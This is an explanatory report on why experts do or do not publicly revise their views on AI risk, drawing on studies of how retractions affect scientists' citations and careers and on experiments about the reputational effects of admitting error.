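# Incentives for experts to publicly revise their views on AI risk

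## What it means for an expert to revise a view in public

Until 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thought that artificial intelligence (AI) with human-level abilities was decades to centuries away. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years (Bengio, 2023).

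An expert revises a view in public by openly stating that it now differs from one they stated before. Some experts on AI risk come to worry more, and others less. Few government officials, journalists or voters can judge the technical arguments for themselves, so they rely on what these experts say, and they learn of a change of mind only if the expert announces it. Whether or not the new view is correct, announcing it may win the expert respect or influence, and it may lose them a job or a friend. These incentives can keep a well-informed expert quiet or encourage a revision that the evidence hardly supports.

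### Private views and public statements

A private view is what an expert believes at a given time, whether or not anyone else has heard it. If someone recommends a restaurant to friends, then has a bad meal there and tells no one, their private view has changed but their public view has not. An expert in that position is a holdout.

Experts who lose confidence in a view without saying so publicly are hard to count, but psychologists have tried asking scientists anonymously. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Only 17% of the cases they described were public. Even then, the scientists had mostly disclosed their loss of confidence in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, where a reader of the original article would be unlikely to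 find it.

The most common reason they gave for silence, at 68%, was not feeling sure enough. Another 46% thought the finding had received too little notice to bother with, 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, and 24% worried about how the admission would look. People may under-report that last motive, even anonymously. The researchers also recruited through social media and mailing lists, several of them devoted to psychology and its methods, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, much of the silence seems to come from people whose new view is half-formed, so a quiet expert isn't necessarily hiding a settled conclusion.

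In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes from experience that it is hard to accept having been wrong "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". The difficulty of admitting error to oneself can stop experts from changing their views even privately. If they do change their views, the difficulty of being seen to have been wrong determines whether they tell anyone.

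### Retracting, correcting, admitting and updating

People use "changing one's mind" for at least four different acts, and the downsides of one are a poor guide to the downsides of another.

A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, and it is self-reported when the authors go to the journal themselves. The psychologists Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, who took part in the project Rohrer and colleagues ran, asked a journal to retract their paper linking women's testosterone levels to their makeup preferences. A colleague who wanted to use their data for teaching had questioned the statistical model, and under a better model the main effect was no longer significant.

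A correction fixes part of a paper without withdrawing it. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* describes an erratum as a fix to a small, isolated part of an otherwise reliable article. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* also allows a journal to retract a paper and republish a repaired version, if the error was honest and the underlying science still appears valid. In a similar case, the psychologist Julia Strand found that a timing fault in a computer program had produced the effect reported in her paper. The journal invited a replacement article and kept the original online with a link to the new one.

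An admission of error is a public statement that one's earlier finding or claim was wrong, with or without a retraction. A cook makes one, for example, by telling friends that the recipe they have all been sharing never really worked. Simine Vazire, another contributor to the same project, wrote that the published results in a paper with 740 citations were cherry-picked from a much larger set of analyses.

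Changing a probability or a date is different in kind from correcting an error. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on Monday and 70% on Tuesday may have been right both times, if new clouds came in between. Medical editors make the same distinction in the ICMJE rules: "Matters of debate and evolving science and methods are not errors". The rules direct such matters to letters, online forums and new papers. An expert who moves from a 5% to a 15% chance of catastrophe, or from 15% to 5%, has nothing to retract and need not have made a mistake.

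In practice, an expert may make more than one kind of revision at once. In his essay, Bengio changes his AI timeline to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and separately says he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that AI research could be used for harm as well as good. Only the second is plainly an admission of error, though a hostile reader could easily take the new timeline as one too.

According to the Council of Science Editors, indexing organisations such as the US National Library of Medicine do not separate articles corrected for honest error from those corrected for misconduct. The UK Reproducibility Network (UKRN), which works to improve the reliability of research, calls retraction a "blunt instrument" for much the same reason: a notice may not distinguish authors who reported their own mistake from authors who committed fraud. This matters when applying lessons from science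 to AI, because retraction is the form of public revision with the best data and probably the one that attracts the most suspicion. Most revisions about AI risk change a probability or date and do not involve a journal or a retraction notice.

### What experts disagree about

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions; and systemic risks, such as damage to employment. The fiercest disputes are about one kind of malfunction, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

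Experts answer three separate questions within that dispute. They are similar to the questions a family might ask when thinking of buying a house by a river, which are whether the river can reach the house at all, how likely a flood is while they live there, and when the old embankment upstream will give way.

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues report that others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and switch off. In the other, it is an agent that may acquire drives of its own, including self-preservation. Respondents did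 not divide neatly between the two, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Individual estimates of AI risk range from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Survey results fall in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

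A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, not of how safe that AI will be. Experts and forecasters can revise a timeline in either direction. As recently as 2020, the median in one public crowd forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By February 2026 the median had moved much closer, to 2033, though this was two years later than the same forecast had given a year before.

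A person can change one of these answers without changing the others, but the answers do affect each other. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, asked its standing panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this happening by 2100 as 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who shortens their timeline will therefore tend to sound more worried, even if they say nothing about danger.

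### What events can settle, and what they cannot

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can be checked once the date arrives, and checking them doesn't require a theory of intelligence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

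A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined. The public AGI forecast requires general robotic abilities, so it could resolve late even if AI already did most desk work, and 80,000 Hours also faults it for leaving out the ability to complete long projects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a different test, whether more than half of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists, and the median forecast for that is 2050. Some of the 17-year gap between this date and the public forecast of 2033 may reflect the two definitions more than any disagreement about the technology. An expert whose predicted date has passed can also easily avoid revising their view by appealing to the definition.

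Estimates of the chance of extinction are harder to check. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it has not happened by 2100, an expert who said 5% and one who said 0.1% can both claim that they expected this result.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that being right about smaller things is not a good reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk from AI. They argue that extinction by AI resembles no past event closely enough for skill elsewhere to carry over, and that errors about rare events barely affect ordinary track records. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. If each is scored on a different set of events, each would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard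 scoring rule, and a trillion under another, for a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation puts the requirement at about a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone will make.

In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The Olympiad result showed that many forecasters had misjudged the pace of AI, but it did not show whose forecasts about extinction to trust.

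Events can still bear on the question without settling it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event would presumably shift opinion, as would its continued absence, but experts would disagree about how much it should.

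This difference affects experts' incentives. An expert whose timeline has visibly failed has an excuse to revise it, since everyone saw the same result, and would be embarrassed not to. An expert who quietly moves from a 20% to a 2% chance of extinction, or the reverse, has no such excuse or pressure, because no event forces them to announce the change. If they do announce it, listeners who dislike it can attribute it to money, fashion or fear.

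### The expert's decision

The choice fits on one line. An expert makes a revision public when

*expected benefits > expected costs in reputation + work + income + friendships.*

An "expected" gain or loss is the size of the gain or loss multiplied by its chance of happening. A one-in-ten risk of losing a $20,000 contract is an expected loss of $2,000. Experts act on their own estimates, so an expert may stay silent for fear of a penalty that would never have come.

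Reputational loss is a fall in others' estimate of an expert's ability or honesty. A plumber who calls back to say that yesterday's diagnosis was wrong may seem less skilled but more honest, so the net effect is not obvious in advance. Revising a view also takes time away from new work. A carpenter who spends Saturday rebuilding last week's fence is not building a new one, and Rohrer and colleagues make the same point about scientists who go back to old papers. An expert may also lose income, like a salesperson who tells customers that the product is worse than advertised, or friends, like a fan who changes football club. These categories overlap because a damaged reputation hurts partly by reducing later work and income, so each loss should be counted only once.

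A good part of an academic's reputation depends on citations, which are references in one paper to another. A committee with two hundred applicants for a post cannot read everything they have written, so it may look at how often other researchers have cited them. This is a crude measure, since people also cite papers to attack them, but citations are easy to count and compare, and they help researchers get jobs, grants and promotion. The University Affairs article *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* conveys Bengio's standing by calling him the world's "most widely-cited computer scientist". Citations can also be used to measure one harm a retraction may do to an author's career. If the author's other papers draw fewer citations after the retraction than similar papers by other authors, the difference is the citation penalty.

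An expert who revises a view in public can gain a clear conscience, credit for candour, influence over policy, and sometimes a new and grateful audience. Speaking first also avoids the greater embarrassment of being exposed by someone else. But much of the benefit goes to other people. A scientist who discloses a flaw in a study, for example, may spare strangers the expense of trying to repeat it, but receives none of the money they save. An expert who weighs only personal gains and losses will therefore stay silent in some cases where the public would be better off knowing. An expert may also revise a view publicly when doing so doesn't benefit the public, if an audience rewards conversion stories well enough.

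Three questions follow. What do experts lose by publicly revising a view? How do those losses affect the visible distribution, the spread of expert opinion as outsiders see it in statements, media and surveys, which can be skewed when mostly people with strong views speak up? And what would reduce the losses? The strongest evidence on the first question comes from scientific publishing, where retractions are dated and economists can compare citations before and after them.

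## What a retraction does to a scientist's citations and career

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists must decide how far to trust everything else its authors have written. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, treat this as a problem in probability. In their model every scientist is either reliable or unreliable, and colleagues cannot tell directly which. Colleagues can only hold some degree of trust, *p*, meaning the probability that the scientist is reliable. Scientists of both kinds occasionally retract a paper, but the unreliable ones do so α times as often. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a retraction moves trust from *p* to

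*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

Suppose colleagues are 80% sure that a scientist is reliable, and unreliable scientists retract papers four times as often as reliable ones. A retraction then lowers their confidence to 50%. Of 1,000 such scientists, 800 are reliable and 200 are not. If 1% of the reliable scientists and 4% of the unreliable ones retract a paper, that makes eight from each group. If unreliable scientists retract only 1.5 times as often, confidence falls to 73%. If both groups retract equally often, it stays at 80%.

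The size of α depends on the kind of retraction. Azoulay and colleagues mention a team that retracted a paper on dragonfly eyes after realising they had analysed a butterfly's genes. Almost anyone could make that kind of mistake, so α is low. Reliable scientists don't invent data, so a retraction for fabrication should have a much higher α.

The effect of a retraction also depends on how much colleagues trusted the scientist beforehand. If they were 99% sure of the scientist, a retraction with α = 4 lowers that only to 96%, because they put it down to bad luck. If they knew the scientist less well and were 67% sure, it drops to 33%. Eminence gives less protection when the evidence is stronger. With α = 25, trust falls from 99% to 80%.

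The same formula can be applied to experts who change their minds about AI risk. α is then the rate at which unreliable experts announce revisions divided by the rate for reliable experts. Azoulay and colleagues assume that α is at least 1, which is sensible for retractions but may be wrong for forecasts. If reliable experts revise twice as often as unreliable ones because they follow the evidence more closely, α is 0.5 and an announcement should raise trust from 80% to 89%. An audience that treats every revision as an admission of error will use an α above 1, and the expert will lose standing whether or not the audience is right.

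### Misconduct and honest mistakes

Azoulay and colleagues used citations as an indirect measure of trust in a scientist. They compared 376 US medical faculty who had at least one retraction with 759 others whose articles had appeared next to the retracted ones in the same journals. They tracked citations to some 70,000 publications that the two groups had produced before the retraction. Citations to later papers might have fallen only because the scientists had lost funding and were doing worse work. But a paper already in print doesn't change, so if readers suddenly cite it less, they have probably changed their opinion of its author.

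The researchers also excluded from their analysis earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one. A retraction can discredit a whole line of research, and *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites evidence that related articles lose 5–10% of their citations. Had those papers been included, a scientist might have seemed to be losing reputation when readers had merely abandoned the topic.

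Yearly citations to the retracted authors' earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the gap appeared to widen over the following years. The fall was 17.6% after misconduct, such as fabricating data, and 8.2% after honest mistakes, such as a contaminated sample or a statistical error. A scientist whose earlier papers drew 500 citations a year would drop to about 412 after misconduct and 459 after a mistake.

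The 8.2% figure is statistically significant but imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 1% to 15%, and the difference between mistakes and misconduct only just passes a one-sided test. Azoulay and colleagues had to work out the cause of each retraction from public documents, and they note that journals often obscure the distinction between error and misconduct to avoid litigation. Some of the supposed mistakes may therefore have been misconduct, and some readers may have suspected misconduct where there was none. Either would make honest mistakes look more damaging than they are.

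The economists then split the authors by standing, using either citations or funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Their estimates imply these falls in yearly citations to earlier work:

| Author's standing before the retraction | Honest mistake | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Other authors, by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
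| Top quarter by NIH funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Other authors, by NIH funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Eminent authors lost no more than others after an honest mistake. The best-funded appear to have lost less, though that could easily be chance. Among eminent authors, those with papers retracted for misconduct clearly lost more than those with papers retracted for mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain whether eminent authors also lost more than less eminent ones after misconduct.

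Even a severe penalty may not end a career. In 1987 the NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading researcher on cholesterol and heart disease, for serious misconduct in a published study. Glueck, who had about 200 publications, had to resign from the University of Cincinnati's medical school and never received NIH funding again. But he became director of a hospital's cholesterol centre and was still an active researcher in 2014.

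Colleagues may react to misconduct by famous scientists more strongly than the evidence warrants. Eminent authors have fewer retractions overall, and if misconduct were a surer sign of an unreliable scientist than honest error, it should also make up a noticeably smaller share of their retractions. The shares were similar, at 38% for eminent authors and 42% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists may misjudge what misconduct reveals, or may withhold citations to deter others. They think it equally plausible that scandals about famous people reach more readers. If so, the penalty for a revision depends partly on how many people hear about it, which is a worry for AI experts whose opinions make the news.

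### Errors that authors report themselves

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) suggests that scientists can limit the damage from a retraction by reporting their own errors first. The study found 1,423 retractions in the Web of Science, a citation database that covers all the main academic fields. In 312 of them (22%), authors had reported the error to the journal themselves.

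Lu and colleagues measured how a retraction affects citations to a scientist's earlier work. They traced about 45,000 earlier papers by 1,737 authors with a single retraction each, and compared each paper with two others from the same field and year that had, on average, the same citation history up to the retraction. When someone other than the authors had reported the error, the earlier papers received 4.7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers in the first two years and 12.5% fewer from the fifth year on, with an average loss of 6.9%. When the authors had reported it themselves, the study detected no loss, and citations may have risen slightly at first.

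The retracted paper itself lost a similar share of citations whoever reported the error. Five or more years later, it was drawing 86% fewer citations than comparable papers if the authors had reported the error and 82% fewer if someone else had. But readers kept trusting the authors' other work when the authors had reported the error themselves.

This may be consistent with the 8.2% penalty for honest mistakes, because authors don't report all their honest mistakes. A rival or a student who cannot reproduce the result may find the error, and the authors may deny it for years. If authors reported a third of these mistakes themselves and lost no citations for them, but lost 12.3% of their citations over the rest, the average loss would be 8.2%. The samples also differ, since Azoulay and colleagues studied only American medical faculty and left out papers close in topic to the retracted one.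 Lu and colleagues may also have missed a loss too small for their study to detect.

A harder problem is that scientists choose which errors to report. Lu and colleagues say that self-reported cases may involve "more innocuous or explainable errors". A chemist who finds that a supplier mislabelled a bottle can explain the problem in a sentence, and will report it more readily than one who was careless for a year. If colleagues forgive the first chemist, they may be responding to the kind of error rather than the confession, so the careless chemist could not count on the same treatment. Unlike citation records, experiments can separate these explanations by having people judge scientists who differ only in whether they admitted the error.

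Even if we take the result at face value, a scientist who privately finds an error may lose fewer citations by staying silent, because the error may never be caught. In Lu and colleagues' data, the average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. If someone else had reported the error, the author's earlier papers together lost another 2.36 a year. A scientist who reports the error therefore loses about 2.9 citations a year for certain, while one who is exposed loses about 5.2. On these averages, a scientist can expect to lose fewer citations by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above roughly 55%.

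The real chance is probably far lower. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, cite an estimate that journals retract about 4 papers in 10,000, whereas 44% of the scientists in Rohrer and colleagues' survey had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Many of those findings would not warrant retraction, but the difference is still very large. Kühberger and colleagues also confirm that a retracted paper loses many of its citations. In their sample of more than 3,000 retracted papers, yearly citations fell from about 4.9 to 1.9, while citations to similar papers rose from 3.9 to 4.7.

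Experts who revise a forecast about AI risk have no paper to withdraw, so they mostly avoid the loss of citations that follows a retraction. Their main risk is to their wider reputation, and scientists who reported their own errors seem to have fared well in that respect.

It is also hard to say how many retractions begin with the authors. Kühberger and colleagues cite an estimate that authors initiate about 60% of retractions where the initiator is known, nearly three times Lu and colleagues' figure for self-reporting. Part of the gap is probably a matter of definition, since authors may ask for a retraction only after a critic has left them little choice. An editor quoted in Retraction Watch's *A college student had to retract her paper* (2026) says that authors who raise concerns about their own work unprompted are "not the most common scenario".

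### Blame within a team

Most papers have several authors, and outsiders rarely know which of them made a mistake. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists receive most of the credit for joint work, and called this the Matthew effect. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, asked whether famous scientists also receive most of the blame. They took 276 retracted team papers whose authors had not reported the error themselves and had no other retractions, and tracked citations to the 732 authors' earlier work.

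After a retraction, yearly citations to earlier work fell by 10.8% for an author of average standing and by little or nothing for eminent authors. Ordinary authors lost the most when they had written the retracted paper with an eminent coauthor. Those whose coauthors had all never published before lost 88% less than those with no such newcomers on the team.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a two-person version of the Bayesian model, in which one bad contribution is enough to make a paper wrong. Suppose a reliable contributor spoils 1% of papers and an unreliable one spoils 5%. Colleagues are 95% sure that a professor is reliable and 60% sure that a junior researcher is, and a paper the two wrote together turns out to be wrong. Confidence in the professor falls only to 90%, but confidence in the junior researcher falls to 35%. If the junior researcher had instead written the paper with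 another junior at 60%, confidence in each would have fallen to 42%. A distinguished coauthor makes the others lose more trust because readers think they are more likely to have caused the error.

If this explanation is right, eminence should stop mattering once everyone knows who was at fault. Jin and colleagues tested this on cases where only one author's name appeared on all of several retracted papers. That author's citations fell sharply, and the economists found no sign that eminence helped. The coauthors' earlier papers even gained citations, perhaps because of the extra attention.

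These results sit awkwardly beside Azoulay and colleagues' finding that eminent scientists pay more for misconduct. The two studies make different comparisons, however. Azoulay and colleagues usually followed one established scientist per paper, left out anyone who was still a student or postdoctoral researcher at the time, and included authors with several retractions. Jin and colleagues compared people on the same paper, in cases where readers had to guess who was responsible. A professor can come off better than a student on the same paper and still lose more than another professor whose paper contained an innocent mistake. (Jin and colleagues also describe Azoulay and colleagues as finding a significant penalty only for misconduct, which is wrong, since the 8.2% fall for mistakes is significant too.)

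*Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2014) found that coauthors published less after a retraction. The drop was larger after fraud than after error, and it was most abrupt for first authors, who are often the junior researchers who did most of the work.

An expert who revises a view on AI risk usually speaks alone, so no coauthor can take the blame or attract it. But the expert's existing reputation still matters. People who already know a famous researcher's work can attribute one wrong forecast to bad luck, whereas a doctoral student's wrong forecast may be most of what people know about them.

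### Who stops publishing

Some scientists leave research altogether after a retraction, which citations to their old papers don't show. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed 14,579 authors of papers that journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. It counted an author as having left at their last recorded publication, or at the start of an unusually long gap in publishing. Two of the three researchers had gone through a retraction themselves, which they say inspired the study.

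Among the retracted authors who had left publishing by 2020, 45.9% left in the year of the retraction or the year before it. This figure excludes everyone who was still publishing in 2020, so it does not mean that nearly half of all retracted authors gave up. The paper's discussion section is worded loosely enough to be misread that way.

Many of those who left research would have left anyway. A student may publish one paper and then take a job outside research, and Kühberger and colleagues report a median of two years between publication and retraction. The end of a short career will therefore often coincide with a retraction by chance.

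Memon and colleagues paired 2,743 authors who had a paper retracted with authors who had no retraction. The two authors in each pair had the same gender, discipline and rank of institution, and had started out with the same number of papers and collaborators. Both had published in the year the retracted paper came out, and their careers had looked similar up to then. The authors with a retraction still stopped publishing earlier. Those within three years of their first publication were much more likely to stop around the time of a retraction than more experienced authors.

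In a separate statistical model of all the retracted authors, the estimated yearly rate of leaving is nearly six times as high after a retraction as before it. (This assumes that the published coefficients are log hazards, as the negative values among them imply.) The true effect is probably smaller, because the sample includes only authors who wrote a paper that a journal later retracted. None of them could have left before writing that paper, which makes the rate of leaving before a retraction look artificially low.

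Public attention seems to worsen a retraction's effect on careers. Memon and colleagues measured attention with the Altmetric score, a weighted count of mentions in news stories, blogs and social media. Three-quarters of the retracted papers received no such mentions in the six months before and after the retraction. The gap in departures between retracted authors and their matches grew as attention rose. The two extreme cases, with scores above 1,000, were the retractions of a study on political persuasion and gay marriage and of a stem-cell paper with falsified images. Both first authors left scientific publishing.

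Those cases also show why it is hard to tell whether attention itself harms careers. Journalists write about the worst offences, and a scientist who appears to have fabricated data may lose their career even without press coverage. More prominent work also draws more attention when it is retracted. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found about 17 extra points on Altmetric, a measure of online attention, around a retraction for every 100 citations the paper had beforehand. Most retracted authors face no public outcry, but an AI expert who announces a change of mind in an interview or an open letter is seeking publicity, so most retractions may be a poor guide to what they should expect.

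Memon and colleagues took 2,348 authors who kept publishing after a retraction, matched them with similar authors, and compared the two groups over the next five years. The authors with retractions kept more of their old collaborators and found more new ones. Their networks were in some ways weaker, because the collaborators who stayed were less senior and had published less, but their new collaborators were more highly cited than the comparison group's.

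When the cause was an honest mistake, the researchers could detect no difference in the seniority, output or citations of either old or new collaborators, though the samples were small. They suggest that colleagues may have offered joint work to show support, or that authors with retractions may have worked harder to keep their contacts. Both groups in this comparison include only people who were still publishing after the retraction date, so the result leaves out the authors whom a retraction hurt most, who had already left.

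### Grants and lasting reputation

The evidence on how retractions affect jobs and grants is much more limited. *Views of a non-probability sample of corresponding authors with retracted publications* (2024) reports a survey sent to 1,089 authors with retracted biomedical papers, 25 of whom gave usable replies. Of the 22 who answered the questions on funding, half thought that retracting one's own paper for an honest error would help a grant application. Only 23% thought so if the publisher or someone else had started the retraction. If others had started it because of misconduct, 77% expected it to hurt the application.

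So few people replied that these percentages describe the opinions of only a couple of dozen people who were willing to discuss an embarrassing subject. The answers still fit the citation evidence, since respondents distinguished error from misconduct and authors who came forward from those who did not.

The same research team had earlier surveyed 224 reviewers who served on grant panels for the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and other funders. The reviewers valued correction in principle but indicated that retractions were not yet a criterion for awarding grants. They also pointed out that CVs seldom show retractions. A panel that doesn't know about a retraction can neither penalise the applicant for it nor credit their honesty. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* likewise describes an academic culture that does not yet reward self-correction,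 although the charity behind Retraction Watch has recently begun giving an award for it.

A scientist can have a paper retracted and still have a distinguished career. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 3.3% of the scientists most cited over their whole careers have at least one retraction. Repeated retractions may do more damage. According to *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, several authors with many retractions ranked among the most cited over their whole careers, but only a minority of them still did in the most recent year. Lost reputation is one possible reason.

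Most of this evidence is also getting old. Azoulay and colleagues and Jin and colleagues studied retractions from 2009 or earlier, and Memon and colleagues studied none after 2015. Retractions have since become far more common. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) notes that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, and links many retractions to paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers. At one publisher, Hindawi, the retraction rate reached 320 per 10,000 publications.

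This growth could have made a retraction more or less damaging to an honest author. If readers now associate retractions with paper mills, they will use a higher α for everyone, and a scientist who reports an innocent mistake will find it harder to convince them it wasn't fraud. But if retractions have become so familiar that readers check the reason before judging the author, a retraction may harm honest scientists less than the older studies found.

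## How people judge scientists who admit they were wrong

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) used invented cases to test whether admitting an error itself protects a scientist's reputation. The participants were 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists.

Each participant read one of four short stories. In two of them, participants thought of a finding of their own that they were particularly proud of, and imagined that another laboratory had repeated the study behind it. The laboratory failed to get the same result, adjusted its methods, failed again, and announced that the effect was probably a fluke. Participants then imagined replying online, either that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that "I still think the effect is real". In the other two stories, the finding and the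 reply were someone else's.

Participants then answered 15 questions about the damage to the scientist's reputation, such as whether the scientist had probably used questionable methods and whether colleagues would still want to collaborate. Their average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher means more damage, were:

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits error | Scientist does not |
|---|---|---|
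| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Participants expected others to judge them much more harshly than they said they would judge others. The gap averaged 0.63 points, or about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), which is a large effect for psychology. Participants also judged another scientist about half a standard deviation more kindly if that scientist admitted being wrong. They were less likely to suspect that scientist of questionable methods, but the admission had no clear effect on whether they wanted to collaborate.

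When participants imagined their own finding failing to replicate, they feared the failure itself but thought admitting they were wrong would make almost no difference. The one exception was that they expected an admission to make people more suspicious of their other work, whereas participants judging someone else were slightly less suspicious after an admission. Of five such comparisons, only this one was statistically significant, so the difference could be due to chance.

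Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much admitting an error damages their reputation. But one group predicted how other scientists would react, while the other described how they would react themselves. If scientists overestimate their own leniency, their colleagues are harsher than the second group's answers suggest, and the fear is less exaggerated than it looks. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought they should give. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been more active.

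### What the public thinks

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, put similar questions to 4,786 American adults. Respondents read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and rated X's ability and ethics on 13-point scales. They then rated X again after each of several possible sequels. Four of these changed the ratings as follows, in standard deviations:

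| What happens next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicates the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X fails to replicate it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X fails to replicate it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moves on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

A quarter of a standard deviation is roughly half a point here, so the changes are modest. Researchers who published their own failure to replicate their result gained as much for ability as those whose result someone else had replicated, and more for ethics. When another researcher failed to replicate the result, the original researcher's ratings fell, particularly if he or she criticised the attempt. But the ratings rose above their starting point if the original researcher agreed that the result might be wrong.

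*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites the same survey as a sign that scientists' fears may be well-founded. The two readings are compatible, because a failed replication can damage a scientist's reputation and an admission can then repair it. Ebersole and colleagues also surveyed 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers, about half of them faculty, and got similar answers. These smaller samples weren't representative, and everyone rated several versions of what happened next in a row, which may have made the virtuous answer easy to spot.

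Fetterman's team has since run five more experiments, in which each participant saw only one response. According to *Common*, Fickman's article for the University of Houston, participants read an invented news story about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate, and who then admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or declined to comment. The team analysed answers from 2,420 Americans. Participants rated scientists who admitted error higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence than those who refused or stayed silent, whether the scientist was a psychologist or a doctor.

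Greater trust in a scientist did not always bring more support for funding them. In two of the three experiments that asked about funding, participants were more willing to have the government fund a scientist who admitted error than one who made no comment. The other, about medicine, found no such difference. The experiments only indirectly support Fickman's claim that admissions increase public trust in science. People who trusted the scientist more also trusted science more, but the admission did not reliably raise trust in science by itself. In the last experiment, it slightly reduced support for funding science in general, compared with a story in which nobody had asked the scientist for comment. An admission may therefore help the scientist who makes it but slightly harm their colleagues.

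Most of these fictional scientists admitted error only after somebody else had found a problem. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) studied reactions to scientists who raise doubts about their own work unprompted. In their first study, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, who said, unprompted, either that he now doubted one of his old studies or that it had no weaknesses. Readers rated him as more honest and well-meaning when he expressed doubt, but no more or less expert, and no more credible about his future research. The effect on honesty was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in honesty ratings.

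A second study brought the total to 702 participants and suggested that the difference came largely from readers disliking the version of Romberg who claimed to have no doubts. Someone who volunteers a doubt may therefore gain little over someone who says nothing. Altenmüller and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted to overgeneralising a result. The admission made readers think the blogger was more honest but less expert.

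How people learn about a scientist's humility may also affect how much they trust the scientist. In experiments with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trusted a scientist more if the researchers described that scientist as intellectually humble. But scientists who tried to express humility directly got mixed results, according to Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility*.

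### Thirteen signed statements

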